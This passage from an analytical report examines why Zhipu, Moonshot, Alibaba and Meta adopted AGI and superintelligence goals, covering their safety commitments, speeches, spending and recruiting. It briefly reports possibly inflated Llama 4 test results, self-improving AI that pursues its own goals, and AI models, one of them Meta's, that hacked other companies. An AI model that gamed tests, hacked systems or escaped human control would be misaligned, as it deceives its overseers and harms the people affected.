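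At least one channel for these ideas dates from 2019, the year Zhipu was founded. That May, the Beijing Academy, Tsinghua and several other institutions published the Beijing AI Principles, which encouraged research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. Zhipu's founders worked at Tsinghua, so both the terms and the worry were present where they worked. The passage is one item in a long list of principles, and nothing connects it to their decision, but it would be wrong to assume that they had never come across the idea.

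Similarly, Yang wrote a paper during his doctorate with Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of neural networks who became one of the best-known voices on AI risk in 2023. They had collaborated years earlier, and Yang says only that good ideas attract collaborators.

Meetings devoted to safety came later. In June 2023, when Zhipu was four years old and Moonshot three months old, the Beijing Academy's conference included a forum on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. The conference's speakers included Altman, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about uncontrolled AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and links Chinese researchers with foreign ones, helped to organise the forum. It has since built a database of more than 40 Chinese safety evaluations, which its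 *AI Safety in China* describes, and took part in the Paris AI summit of February 2025.

Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK government, which organised the agreement with South Korea, listed 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank. The drafters had approached other Chinese firms beforehand, and Carnegie cautions that their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

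Zhipu signed five years after its founding and about three years after it started building large models, so signing can't explain its AGI goal. It does show that the company was willing to say publicly that some models might be too dangerous to build. Signing also placed a Chinese start-up beside the leading American laboratories, which would have been attractive for reasons other than safety.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic version of the Seoul commitments, announced by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data, be more open and support safety research. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* names Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent among the signatories, and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About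 AI Safety?* adds DeepSeek. AI Frontiers finds that the commitments closely mirror the Seoul text, so most of China's large AI developers had agreed to similar wording within seven months of the international agreement.

DeepSeek signed the commitments about a year and a half after it announced that it would build AGI. Even if Zhipu and Moonshot were among the other 12 signatories, they signed too late for the commitments to have influenced their goals. Alibaba, by contrast, signed before its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented his plan for superintelligence in 2025. But Baidu also signed, despite its scepticism about AGI, which suggests that the commitments did little to spread the goal.

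Yang had heard the warnings by February 2024. Asked about Hinton's repeated calls for safety, he said they showed that Hinton had "great confidence" in how far the technology would advance. There is no record that Yang reacted this way before 2023, but if he did, the safety community might have strengthened his ambition without making him afraid. When Tencent News asked how he would protect humanity if he ended up running the leading AI company, he said it was too early to think about it, though he was willing to add more safety measures to his models.

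### Would they have done it without ChatGPT?

Zhipu probably would have pursued large models without ChatGPT, since its founders were already training them. Advances in what these models could do are a good explanation for the founders' interest in AGI, though an older academic ambition may also have contributed. ChatGPT made the work much easier to finance and may have encouraged the company to describe it as AGI. The company's later recollections can't establish whether Tang Jie already had AGI in mind, but a dated statement of his from between 2019 and 2022 could.

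Moonshot probably would not have been founded without OpenAI's success. Yang would have gone on believing in scaling, and perhaps in AGI, but by his own account an independent company could not have raised the money. The capability explanation therefore accounts for his goal but not for the firm's existence. OpenAI's influence on Moonshot was rivalry only in a loose sense. Yang said that Moonshot was not built to compete, and when asked about ByteDance's chatbot in November 2024, he said it would be a great outcome whoever achieved AGI. The head of a smaller company might well say this about a much richer competitor, but it also fits with his having worked on language models since 2017. OpenAI mattered to him mainly because it showed that the approach worked and that investors would fund it.

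## Alibaba: a cloud company's plan for superintelligence

Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce group that also rents computers and software to other companies over the internet. Alibaba says this cloud business is the largest in Asia and the fourth largest in the world. In 2025 it became the first of China's established technology giants to announce that it was pursuing AGI and then superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, is one of the company's 18 founders and has run the cloud division since 2023.

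Liang Wenfeng and Yang Zhilin started companies to work on AGI. Wu already ran a business that earns money when customers use a lot of computing, so he had good reason to promote AGI whether or not he believed in it.

### When AGI became the "primary objective"

In September 2024, at Alibaba Cloud's annual Apsara Conference in Hangzhou, Wu said that the world was still in the early stages of the "AGI transformation", according to *AliViews* on Alizila, Alibaba's news site. The remark described the state of the technology and did not commit Alibaba to building AGI.

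Wu made the commitment on 20 February 2025, in a call with financial analysts. He said "AI" more than 20 times by Alibaba's (2025) count, but his prepared remarks did not mention AGI. Alicia Yap of Citigroup then asked how AI would affect the cloud division's revenue and margins, and how much Alibaba planned to spend. Wu replied through an interpreter that "our first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to StatementDog's transcript, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*.

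Wu gave two reasons. First, existing uses of AI, such as search and writing, had appeared because models kept getting more intelligent, so he expected better models to create more uses. Second, he thought AGI would be enormously valuable. He defined it as AI that can replace or achieve 80% of human capabilities, and pointed out that wages make up about half of global GDP. According to Alibaba's summary of the call, he added that AI would very likely become the world's largest industry if AGI were achieved.

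Both reasons are commercial, and Wu gave them while justifying a large increase in spending. Fortune (2025) reported that Alibaba's shares rose as much as 11% that day, although the company had also announced good results.

DeepSeek had become famous only weeks earlier, and another analyst asked whether its free models meant that AI profits would now go to suppliers of computing power. Wu said the differences between companies' models were narrowing, and that all models, open or closed, would need a cloud to run on. He called cloud computing the "clearest monetization pathway" for AI. DeepSeek was therefore both a rival to Alibaba's models and a source of business for its cloud. The timing fits the rivalry explanation, but Wu didn't present AGI as a way to catch up with anyone.

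### Three stages to superintelligence

Alibaba began to talk publicly about superintelligence soon afterwards. On 29 April 2025 the company described its new Qwen3 models as a milestone on the way to AGI and ASI, as Ticong (2025) reported in *Alibaba Debuts Qwen3, Calling It a ‘Significant Milestone in AGI and ASI’*. On 24 September Wu devoted his keynote at the Apsara Conference to superintelligence.

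Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* has a full translation of Wu's remarks. Wu said that AGI "now appears inevitable" and would be only a beginning, because AI would then surpass human cognition and improve itself. He expected AGI to free people from 80% of their routine work. He said superintelligence would act as "super scientists" and engineers, and could solve problems in medicine, energy and climate, or even make interstellar travel possible. He described three stages on the way to superintelligence.

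**Emergence of intelligence.** Models learn from the text that people have put on the internet. With enough training, they acquire general abilities that nobody programmed one by one, such as holding a conversation or reasoning in several steps. Wu cited AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad to show how far this had gone.

In the autonomous action stage, a person sets a goal, and the model breaks it into steps and carries them out with tools. The model writes a request to another program, such as a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Wu considered coding the critical skill, since a model that can write software can make the tools it lacks. He placed the world of 2025 in this stage but said agents still mostly handled short, standard tasks.

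In the **self-iteration** stage, AI surpasses people, and Wu named two requirements for it. The first is raw data from the physical world. He said a car company's chief executive plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, while an AI with all the underlying data about the vehicle could design a much better one. The second is self-learning, which includes what Liang calls continual learning. Wu expected future models to adjust their parameters after every interaction, and eventually to build their own training systems and redesign their own architecture.

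Models could already do much of what Wu described under emergence and autonomous action. Self-iteration depends on unsolved research. Trial and error works well for code, which a computer can test in seconds, but a car company may wait years to find out whether a design succeeded. Constant retraining can also make a model lose skills it already had. In the speech, Wu did not explain how to overcome either problem or say when he expected self-iteration to arrive.

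Wu's definition of AGI also changed. In February he defined it as AI with 80% of human capabilities. In September he defined it as a system with human-like general cognitive abilities, and the 80% referred to routine work. These are very different standards, because a machine could do most routine work while lacking many human abilities. Fortune had called AGI "a somewhat hazy goal" when it reported on Alibaba's plans in April, and the keynote did not make it clearer. Wu also did not say how far a system must surpass people to count as superintelligent, or whether it must do so in nearly every field, as Bostrom's definition requires.

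### Would Alibaba have spent the money anyway?

In February 2025 Alibaba announced that it would invest 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten. At the September keynote Wu promised to exceed that, though zhangxinyue (2025) noted in the Chinese outlet TMTPost that he didn't say by how much. Wu also expected Alibaba Cloud's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022, and presented this as preparation for the era of ASI.

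This was a serious gamble. Spread evenly, 380 billion yuan comes to about 32 billion a quarter, roughly the cloud division's revenue in the last quarter of 2024. Alibaba's free cash flow had already fallen 31% in that quarter, mainly because of spending on cloud infrastructure.

But Alibaba's spending rose before Wu announced the goal. Yap pointed out on the February call that capital spending had almost doubled in the last quarter of 2024, to 31 billion yuan. Alibaba was already spending at about the rate of the three-year plan. Declaring AGI the company's goal gave investors a reason for the higher spending, but there is little sign that it caused the increase.

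The energy target is similarly ambiguous. Tenfold growth in ten years is about 26% a year. KrASIA's *Alibaba Cloud lays out vision for artificial superintelligence at Apsara Conference 2025* (2025), a translated report from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, also puts the cloud division's latest annual revenue growth at 26%. A cloud company that expected only to keep growing at its current pace could have set much the same target, although the comparison is rough because computing gets more efficient and prices change.

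Customers were also asking for the capacity. Wu had said in September 2024 that AI drove more than half of new demand for computing, according to Pandaily's *Alibaba CEO Eddie Wu*. By February 2025, 60% to 70% of new demand at Alibaba was for inference (running finished models rather than training new ones). Wu predicted in the keynote that only five or six "super AI clouds" would survive worldwide, which would be a reason to build quickly regardless of his views on superintelligence.

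Giving away models also helps Alibaba's cloud business. By September 2025 it had released more than 300 models for anyone to download, and many of the people who use them need to rent computers to run them.

Alibaba would therefore probably have done most of its infrastructure spending without the goal of superintelligence. Its research is better evidence of whether the goal affected its decisions. Alibaba could have stopped developing its own models and still sold computing by hosting DeepSeek's, but it kept training larger versions of Qwen. This suggests that it wanted to advance the technology as well as supply it, although a strong model of its own also helps to attract customers.

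### How observers read the speech

In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, Afra Wang (2025), who writes about Chinese technology, said the keynote was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. She had previously described a "faith gap" in China, where people in the industry talked constantly about AGI without believing in it. Executives preferred practical phrases such as "empowering thousands of industries". Wu rarely spoke in public, which made the speech more surprising.

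Wang also observed that China had no public voices on AI risk like Yudkowsky or Tallinn. If she is right, Wu is less likely to have heard the warnings from a prominent Chinese advocate. He could still have heard them from the Chinese institutions that had been discussing AI safety since 2019, or from foreign sources, since Wang says Chinese founders study Silicon Valley very closely.

Wang's account suggests a political reason for Alibaba's late start. In 2020 its co-founder Jack Ma criticised China's financial regulators in a speech, and the planned share offering of Ant, its financial affiliate, abruptly collapsed. Regulators then moved against other large technology companies, and executives stopped presenting grand visions of the future. Wang thinks DeepSeek's success changed the mood by making technological ambition a matter of national pride. Wu may therefore have believed in AGI for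 years before it seemed safe to say so. There is no direct evidence of this, but his earlier silence is only weak evidence against it.

Others thought Alibaba's cloud business better explained its superintelligence goal. The editor of ChinaTalk, which republished Wang's essay, thought Wu sounded sincere but gave more weight to what investors wanted to hear. Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose more than 9% during the day of the speech. In NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*, published that October, researcher Irene Zhang said Wu's vision was "directly based on Alibaba's business model". Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment noted the grandiose goal but said that "in reality, they're selling cloud services".

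Zhang's point fits the details of the speech. In Wu's plan, models would replace operating systems, run in the cloud and learn from the raw data of companies in every industry. All three would bring business to Alibaba Cloud.

In the same NBC News report, Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, rejected the common view that China cares only about applications. She said that some Chinese researchers and parts of the government had long been interested in AGI and superintelligence, but that this was mainly the view of smaller start-ups like DeepSeek. Her account is compatible with Wang's reading, because the goal could still be new for a company as large as Alibaba. It also means that Wu could have learned of the goal in China, from DeepSeek or Alibaba's own researchers.

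### Borrowed words and missing risks

Most of Wu's terms were already familiar in the United States. Wang wrote that the speech "borrows heavily from Silicon Valley's apocalyptic optimism". KrASIA compared the roadmap to Google DeepMind's six levels of AGI, the highest of which is "superhuman". The resemblance is loose because DeepMind's levels rank how well a system performs, while Wu's stages describe whether AI is learning from people, assisting them or surpassing them.

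Wu's self-improving machine and his "singularity" are closer to the tradition of Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. But he likely encountered these ideas indirectly, because OpenAI had been writing publicly about superintelligence since at least May 2023, and the vocabulary was widespread in the industry by September 2025. He could have given the speech without having read any of the original texts.

OpenAI's 2023 article was about how to govern superintelligence. Towards the end of his keynote, Wu asked a related question about how people would coexist with an intelligence beyond their own. He answered, "We are optimistic about the future." He then described programmers who give an instruction and have a finished system overnight, and a future in which each person might have the equivalent of 100 GPUs working for them. He did not discuss who would control a system that redesigns itself, or what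 would happen if its aims differed from its owners'.

Alibaba must have known about such concerns, because it signed China's domestic AI safety commitments in December 2024, two months before Wu named AGI as its goal. But there is no sign that they influenced him. Wu had two good opportunities in 2025 to say that he chose the goal out of fear of a catastrophe, or of the wrong company building AGI first, and he talked about productivity and markets both times. Executives do have reason not to frighten customers at a product conference, and NBC News remarked that American technology executives might have given much the same speech.

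### From Wuzhen to Qwen 5

Six weeks after saying that the path to superintelligence was becoming clearer, Wu sounded more cautious at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 7 November 2025. In the edited transcript, *The Next Generation of Computers is the Super AI Cloud* (zhangxinyue, 2025), he calls autonomous action the transition to AGI and says that the world is at the very beginning of that transition and that superintelligence "remains far in the future".

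Wu also connected his plans to the Chinese government's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy and society by 2035. According to an analysis by Sheehan that Wang quotes, the policy does not cite AGI as the reason for these changes. Wu spent much of the speech on access for old people, children and people with disabilities, and ended by promising a "secure, and inclusive" future. He had kept the goal but made it less prominent for an audience interested in national policy. One would expect this if AGI were partly a label, but a sincere believer might also adapt his speech to his listeners.

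Superintelligence was prominent again at the Apsara Conference on 22 September 2026. The Business Times' *Alibaba unveils sweeping strategy encompassing AI models, chips and data centres*, a Reuters report, says that Alibaba was training Qwen 4 and expected its successors, Qwen 4.5 and Qwen 5, to reach 5 to 10 trillion parameters. Its largest model at the time, Qwen 3.8 Max, had 2.4 trillion. Wu had described self-iteration as a future stage a year earlier, but he now said the team had made "meaningful progress" on recursive self-improvement, with models that identify their own limitations, design experiments and produce training data. Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026) adds that the models did this with limited human involvement.

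He also predicted that machines would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much "thinking" as all of humanity, up from less than 3% as much in 2026. Enough ordinary machine thinking could fulfill this forecast without any system being superintelligent. It would also require an enormous amount of computing, which Alibaba sells.

Wu set a target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032 and said that demand "far outpaces our supply capabilities". Because of the shortage, Alibaba gives up rental revenue when it uses chips to train Qwen 5. Its willingness to do so for a more capable model later is better evidence of commitment than the building programme. How much revenue it loses depends on how it divides its chips between research and customers, and it may recover some of that revenue if the new model attracts more cloud business.

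## Meta: from open research to Superintelligence Labs

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and makes most of its money from advertising. It opened an AI research laboratory in 2013, but its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, did not declare AGI a goal until January 2024, and he turned to superintelligence in June 2025. Zuckerberg had heard the safety community's warnings years earlier and publicly rejected them, unlike Liang Wenfeng, who has no known early contact with that community.

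### LeCun's laboratory

Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of neural networks, founded Meta's research laboratory FAIR (now short for Fundamental AI Research). Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that FAIR never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence and that LeCun avoided even the term AGI.

LeCun was still interested in human-level AI. In April 2025 he told Fortune that FAIR was refocusing on an "ambitious and long-term goal", which he called advanced machine intelligence. He doubted that large language models would ever reach human level. But his comments to Fortune came twelve years after he founded FAIR, so they are weak evidence of what he or Zuckerberg wanted in 2013.

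Meta's later goal does not seem to have come from LeCun's ambition. Zuckerberg bet on large language models rather than LeCun's research ideas, and he eventually placed FAIR inside a division run by someone other than LeCun. When Zuckerberg had dinner with Hassabis, around the time FAIR opened, AI seems to have been only one of several technologies that excited him.

### AGI for products and for recruiting

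Zuckerberg announced the new goal in an interview with The Verge on 18 January 2024, fourteen months after the release of ChatGPT. He had no timeline for AGI and no exact definition of it. According to OODA Loop, which reprinted part of the interview, he said Meta had concluded that "we need to build for general intelligence" to make the products it wanted. He also moved FAIR into the same part of the company as the team that built AI products. In a post on Threads, quoted in Silicon Republic's *Meta focuses research efforts on ‘general intelligence’ AI* (2024), he promised to open-source general intelligence "responsibly" and make it widely available.

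The products were assistants that could plan a holiday, book a restaurant or write a letter. Fortune (2024) wrote that Zuckerberg clearly did not want Meta to be left behind as chatbots turned into agents. Such products give a technical reason to pursue general AI, because people ask an assistant for all sorts of things and engineers can't build a separate feature for each request. But an assistant only has to be broadly useful, which it could be while still falling far short of people at most cognitive tasks.

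Zuckerberg openly gave recruitment as his other reason. He said it was important to tell people about the goal because "a lot of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems". *Meta joins rivals in pursuit of human-level AI* (2024), a Reuters report published in The Star, concluded that he had adopted the goal largely to attract the best engineers. Competition for them was fierce, and Google was reportedly offering some of its researchers seven-figure stock grants to keep them from leaving for OpenAI.

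This makes AGI sound like a label aimed more at future employees than at customers or investors. It also suggests that the goal reached Meta through recruiting. Zuckerberg needed researchers who already wanted to build AGI, and many of the most sought-after ones worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where building it was the official aim. A company that recruits this way may become more committed to AGI than its chief executive intended, because its new staff will expect to do the work they were promised.

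The date and the reasons both point to rivalry. Goldman writes that Zuckerberg had already spent billions on generative AI to catch up with OpenAI after ChatGPT. He had known about the technology through FAIR for a decade without declaring the goal, which suggests that its capability alone doesn't explain his decision. ChatGPT may have convinced him that language models worked, though.

### Llama 4 and the call to Wang

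Meta's open Llama models were popular in 2023 and 2024 and helped the company recover from its disappointing investment in the metaverse. Goldman reports that Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely seen as a flop. Critics thought Meta had rushed the release and possibly inflated the test results, though a Meta executive denied that the company had trained Llama on the test questions, according to Fortune (2026). Meta also seemed to be falling behind DeepSeek in open models, and it was losing staff. Boris Cherny, for example, had left for Anthropic, where he created Claude Code, a popular programming tool.

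Zuckerberg later said that Meta was "not happy with the trajectory that we were on with Llama 4" and that he was prepared to rebuild the team. In April he sent a WhatsApp message to Alexandr Wang, the 28-year-old chief executive of Scale AI, asking if he had time for a call. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026), based on a podcast in which both men appeared, reports that they talked for about 44 minutes and that two days later Wang sent a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's position.

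Zuckerberg recalls that Wang's first point was that Meta needed a small number of very good people. Wang also recommended being willing to start from scratch. Zuckerberg therefore needed someone who could persuade the best researchers to leave their laboratories. Neither man mentions superintelligence in his published recollections of the memo, so it is unclear whether Wang proposed the new goal or only a way to build a better model.

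### $14.3 billion for a chief AI officer

Scale AI hires contractors around the world to label the data that companies use to train models. Its customers included Meta and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% non-voting stake in Scale, and Wang joined Meta. Goldman notes that large technology companies had come to favour such deals, which bring in a start-up's people and are harder for antitrust regulators to block than a full acquisition.

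Meta got more than one executive for the price, since Scale was a valuable business and other employees came with Wang. But Goldman (2025) points out in a second article, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*, that Wang was not a computer scientist and would be leading a large group of them. Zuckerberg probably valued him for his knowledge of the industry and his ability to recruit.

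Meta had also tried to buy Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence. Sutskever refused, as CNBC reported in a story repeated by ETCentric's *Meta Bows Superintelligence Labs, Continues AI Recruitment*. Zuckerberg then hired Daniel Gross, who had been running the company with Sutskever. Meta also hired Gross's investment partner Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software site GitHub.

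On 30 June Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs to staff in a memo, which Fortune published in full. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". The division would include FAIR, the Llama and product teams, and a new laboratory for the next generation of models, which he expected to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". Wang would lead the division as chief AI officer, and Friedman would run products and applied research.

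Zuckerberg then named 11 researchers who had joined or were about to. Seven came from OpenAI.

| Former employer | Researchers | Earlier work Zuckerberg mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu, Shengjia Zhao | ChatGPT, GPT-4, GPT-4o and the "o-series" of reasoning models |
| Google DeepMind | Jack Rae, Pei Sun | Gemini, including its reasoning and coding |
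| Anthropic | Joel Pobar | Running finished models; before that, 11 years at Meta |
| Sesame, a voice AI start-up | Johan Schalkwyk | The voice assistant Maya |

Meta was rumoured to have offered some OpenAI staff $100 million. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said it felt as though someone was "breaking into our home". Rivalry would explain this hiring, which was very unlike DeepSeek's reliance on recent graduates. But Meta also lacked people who had trained a leading reasoning model. Most of those people worked for its rivals, so Meta would have had to recruit from them whatever its reasons for wanting such a model.

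In the memo, Zuckerberg gave only optimistic and competitive reasons for the goal. He argued that Meta could afford more computing than smaller laboratories, knew how to build products for billions of people and led the market for AI glasses. He did not mention danger, and his descriptions of the 11 researchers included nothing about safety.

### What "personal superintelligence" means

In the memo Zuckerberg called his aim "personal superintelligence for everyone". He explained the phrase a month later, on 30 July 2025, in a public letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see "glimpses" of its AI systems improving themselves. Superintelligence, he said, would help individuals achieve their goals, create things, have adventures and become better friends. It would know its owner well because devices such as glasses would let it see and hear what they did.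 He contrasted this with unnamed others in the industry who, he said, wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity to live on "a dole of its output".

Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets a very high standard of ability, while Zuckerberg's phrase "personal superintelligence" specifies only whom the machine serves. An assistant could know its owner's habits and give good advice on hobbies without being better than a person at most things. Zuckerberg's favourite use of Muse, the assistant Meta released in 2026, is to have it watch him practise martial arts and coach him between rounds, which a human coach can also do. If personal superintelligence means a very good assistant, Meta could achieve it long before anyone built the machine Bostrom described.

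Calling superintelligence "personal" also assumes that it will do what its owner wants. The safety community considers ensuring this the central unsolved problem. Bostrom feared that a system much smarter than people might pursue its own goals, in which case it would matter little who owned the glasses it ran on.

The phrase suits Meta's business of selling advertising and glasses. When the company reorganised its AI division again in August 2025, analysts told Fortune (2025) that investors wanted products that would keep people engaged and sell more advertisements, and saw superintelligence as a way to get them.

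Zuckerberg has used "superintelligence" for both a helpful assistant and a system powerful enough to dominate the world. He describes the second in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from 10 August 2026. In it, a self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. It could then command more intelligence than everyone else combined and become "the singular superintelligence we fear". This is close to what Good and Bostrom had in mind.

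### What Meta has spent on it

Meta's spending on AI is harder to dismiss than its talk of superintelligence. In late 2025, Zuckerberg had to decide on spending that he later estimated offhand at $100 billion or $200 billion. "We haven't seen the models yet," he recalled on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*. Witman reports that Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, took Wang aside many times that winter to warn him that it would be very bad for the company if the model failed.

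Meta spent $72.2 billion on capital projects in 2025 and expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion in 2026. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, reports that capital spending reached $31.08 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $17.01 billion a year earlier. Meta's free cash flow that quarter was only $784 million, on advertising revenue of $59.36 billion.

Unlike Alibaba, Meta has had no large cloud business to fall back on, so its spending is better evidence of commitment. But Meta can also use the computers for advertising. Its software for automating advertising campaigns, which chooses audiences and budgets, was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $75 billion a year by the same quarter, so some of the investment would make sense even for a company that only wanted to sell advertisements. Advertising is a much weaker explanation for the price Meta paid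 for Wang and the researchers, since companies can improve advertising software without hiring the people who built ChatGPT.

The results came slowly. In March 2026 Meta delayed a model code-named Avocado because it had fallen short of rival models in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing, according to *Meta Is Delaying Its ‘Superintelligent’ AI Model After Performance Issues* (Small, 2026). In April the company released Muse Spark, the first model in its new series, which scored well but did not match the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Zuckerberg later admitted that progress on agents had not accelerated as he expected, The Decoder reports. Only Muse Wonder, released on 12 October 2026, more than 15 months after the memo, was good enough for Meta to call it a frontier model.

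Throughout this period Zuckerberg gave much the same reason for building models as he had in January 2024. He said in the podcast that superintelligence would help Meta run its business better. He added that by training its own models, Meta could get the particular mix of skills its products needed, such as understanding images and video.

### Who had heard the warnings

Zuckerberg had known about the arguments for AI risk since at least 2017. In a live video that July, he said that people who spread doomsday scenarios about AI were irresponsible. Musk replied on Twitter that he had talked to Zuckerberg about the subject and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was limited. LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was among the best-known critics of the idea that AI threatened human survival.

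Musk's early warnings seem to have had little effect on Zuckerberg's decision in January 2024 to make AGI a goal. Zuckerberg could have rejected the danger and still accepted the claim that AI would become extraordinarily powerful, but he announced the goal six and a half years after the warnings and soon after a competitor's success.

The people he turned to in 2025 had closer ties to the safety community. Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March, a month before Zuckerberg's call and three months before joining Meta to build superintelligence. His co-authors were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The paper warned that superintelligence could upset the balance of power between countries, and proposed that states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to deter any of them from trying to dominate the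 others.

Wang may have brought the goal to Meta. Zuckerberg praised him in the June memo for his "clear sense of the historic importance of superintelligence", and there is no sign that Meta used the word as an official goal before Wang was involved. But Zuckerberg's own recollections of Wang's advice are about recruiting. Goldman writes that superintelligence had by then become a common way for AI companies to attract talent, so Zuckerberg could have taken the goal from OpenAI or from the researchers he was trying to hire.

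Gross has a clear tie to the AI-risk community through his last job, at Safe Superintelligence, which exists to build superintelligence safely. Friedman's ties are less clear. He co-hosted a private Scale AI Security Summit in Utah in November 2023, but Scale also worked with the US Department of Defense, so "security" could have meant military matters. Both men reportedly put money into an investment fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher who predicted in 2024 that AGI could arrive by 2027. However, an investor could back that fund because he believed the forecast and wanted to profit from it, without fearing the outcome.

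Most of the 11 researchers knew the safety community, but Zuckerberg hired them after he had chosen the goal. The same is true of Gross, as far as the public record shows. Their earlier employers may influence how Meta pursues superintelligence, but did not influence its decision to do so. Wang and Friedman were closer to that decision. According to Zuckerberg's memo, he and Wang had worked together for several years, and Friedman had sat on a Meta advisory group for the past year. Either could have influenced Zuckerberg before he settled on superintelligence, though neither tie explains why he had already declared AGI a goal.

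### Safety through a balance of power

In his July 2025 letter, Zuckerberg briefly warned that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released as open source. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a possible retreat from the open-source policy Zuckerberg had announced with the AGI goal. Besides safety, Zuckerberg had a competitive reason to keep models closed, because Meta was about to spend enormous sums on models that rivals could otherwise copy. In August 2026 Meta began releasing open models again, starting with Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal computer.

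He gave his fullest answer to the safety community in the essay he published that month. He was surprised that so many people developing AI were "filled with doom", and did not understand why anyone would rush to build it if they believed it would make most of humanity irrelevant. He thinks no single superintelligence can be good for everyone, because people want incompatible things. He argues that safety should instead come from giving everyone a superintelligent agent, so that the agents check one another as people and companies do. For example, he says the courts would become less fair if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer than they are now if everyone had one.

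The example works because each lawyer is loyal to a client, but it is uncertain whether an AI agent would be loyal to its user. Billions of agents based on one Meta model might also share its flaws, which would make them poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this, and says it would help to have several laboratories whose models have different values. He also argues that people won't trust an agent that acts against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise one, the problem of aligning it with them must have been solved. But users can judge only the behaviour they see, and they may find it hard to scrutinise a system much smarter than they are.

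His position on self-improving AI is more troubling. He argues that any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing to it will fall behind, so Meta must do it too. He would reserve the "significant majority" of Meta's computing for people's own goals, but the rest could still be very large, since the company spends more than $130 billion a year. He concedes that such a system would pursue its own goals, but doesn't consider this harmful in itself as long as people hold the balance of power. Altman had made a similar argument in his 2015 email to Musk.

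Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something "exponentially smarter, faster, and more capable". According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Aguirre pointed to recent incidents in which AI models, including one of Meta's, had hacked other companies. He called for governments to pause advanced AI development.

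Zuckerberg also announces in the essay that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for model releases and review whether each model meets them. This gives people other than him a formal say, but he controls the company, as he acknowledges, so the directors' independence is limited. He says laboratories should keep reducing the risks of biological and chemical weapons, and that Meta should adjust its strategy if "harmful examples emerge". That is a weaker standard than the Seoul commitments, which Meta signed four months after declaring its AGI goal and which apply even if no one has yet been harmed.

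In September 2026, amid calls for the industry to slow down, Zuckerberg said that it did not need to. Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic* summarises his post as saying that a laboratory that thinks its model is unsafe can delay it without waiting for competitors to agree. He said that Meta had delayed Muse by several months for safety testing and security reviews. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) adds that he expected legal and financial penalties to make companies careful, and that he encouraged other laboratories to have outside experts review their work, as Meta does.

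The delay is a real sacrifice if safety was the reason for it, though outsiders can't easily check the reason. Penalties work best when a court can trace the harm to a company and the company can afford to pay for it. The catastrophes the safety community fears would not meet those conditions. Zuckerberg also undermines the claim that each laboratory can safely set its own pace when he writes in his own essay that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" and that laboratories which hold back from self-improvement will fall behind.

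Wang sounded much more alarmed two months later. In posts from 22 and 23 November 2026, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he said that decisions made over the next year would set the course of humanity and that people would find it nearly impossible to control an AI 1,000 times smarter than they are. He denied that this outcome was inevitable and defended Meta's record, citing the Muse delay and a voluntary accord on superintelligence that Meta and its rivals had signed. He added that much of what he was saying "has been said by the leaders of other labs". Gross, meanwhile, was helping to lead the group that plans how Meta obtains and allocates computing power, according to News India Times' *Meta’s Long-Time Head Of Infrastructure, Engineering Santosh Janardhan To Depart In 2027* (2026).

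## Microsoft and Amazon: backers of AGI laboratories that started their own AGI teams

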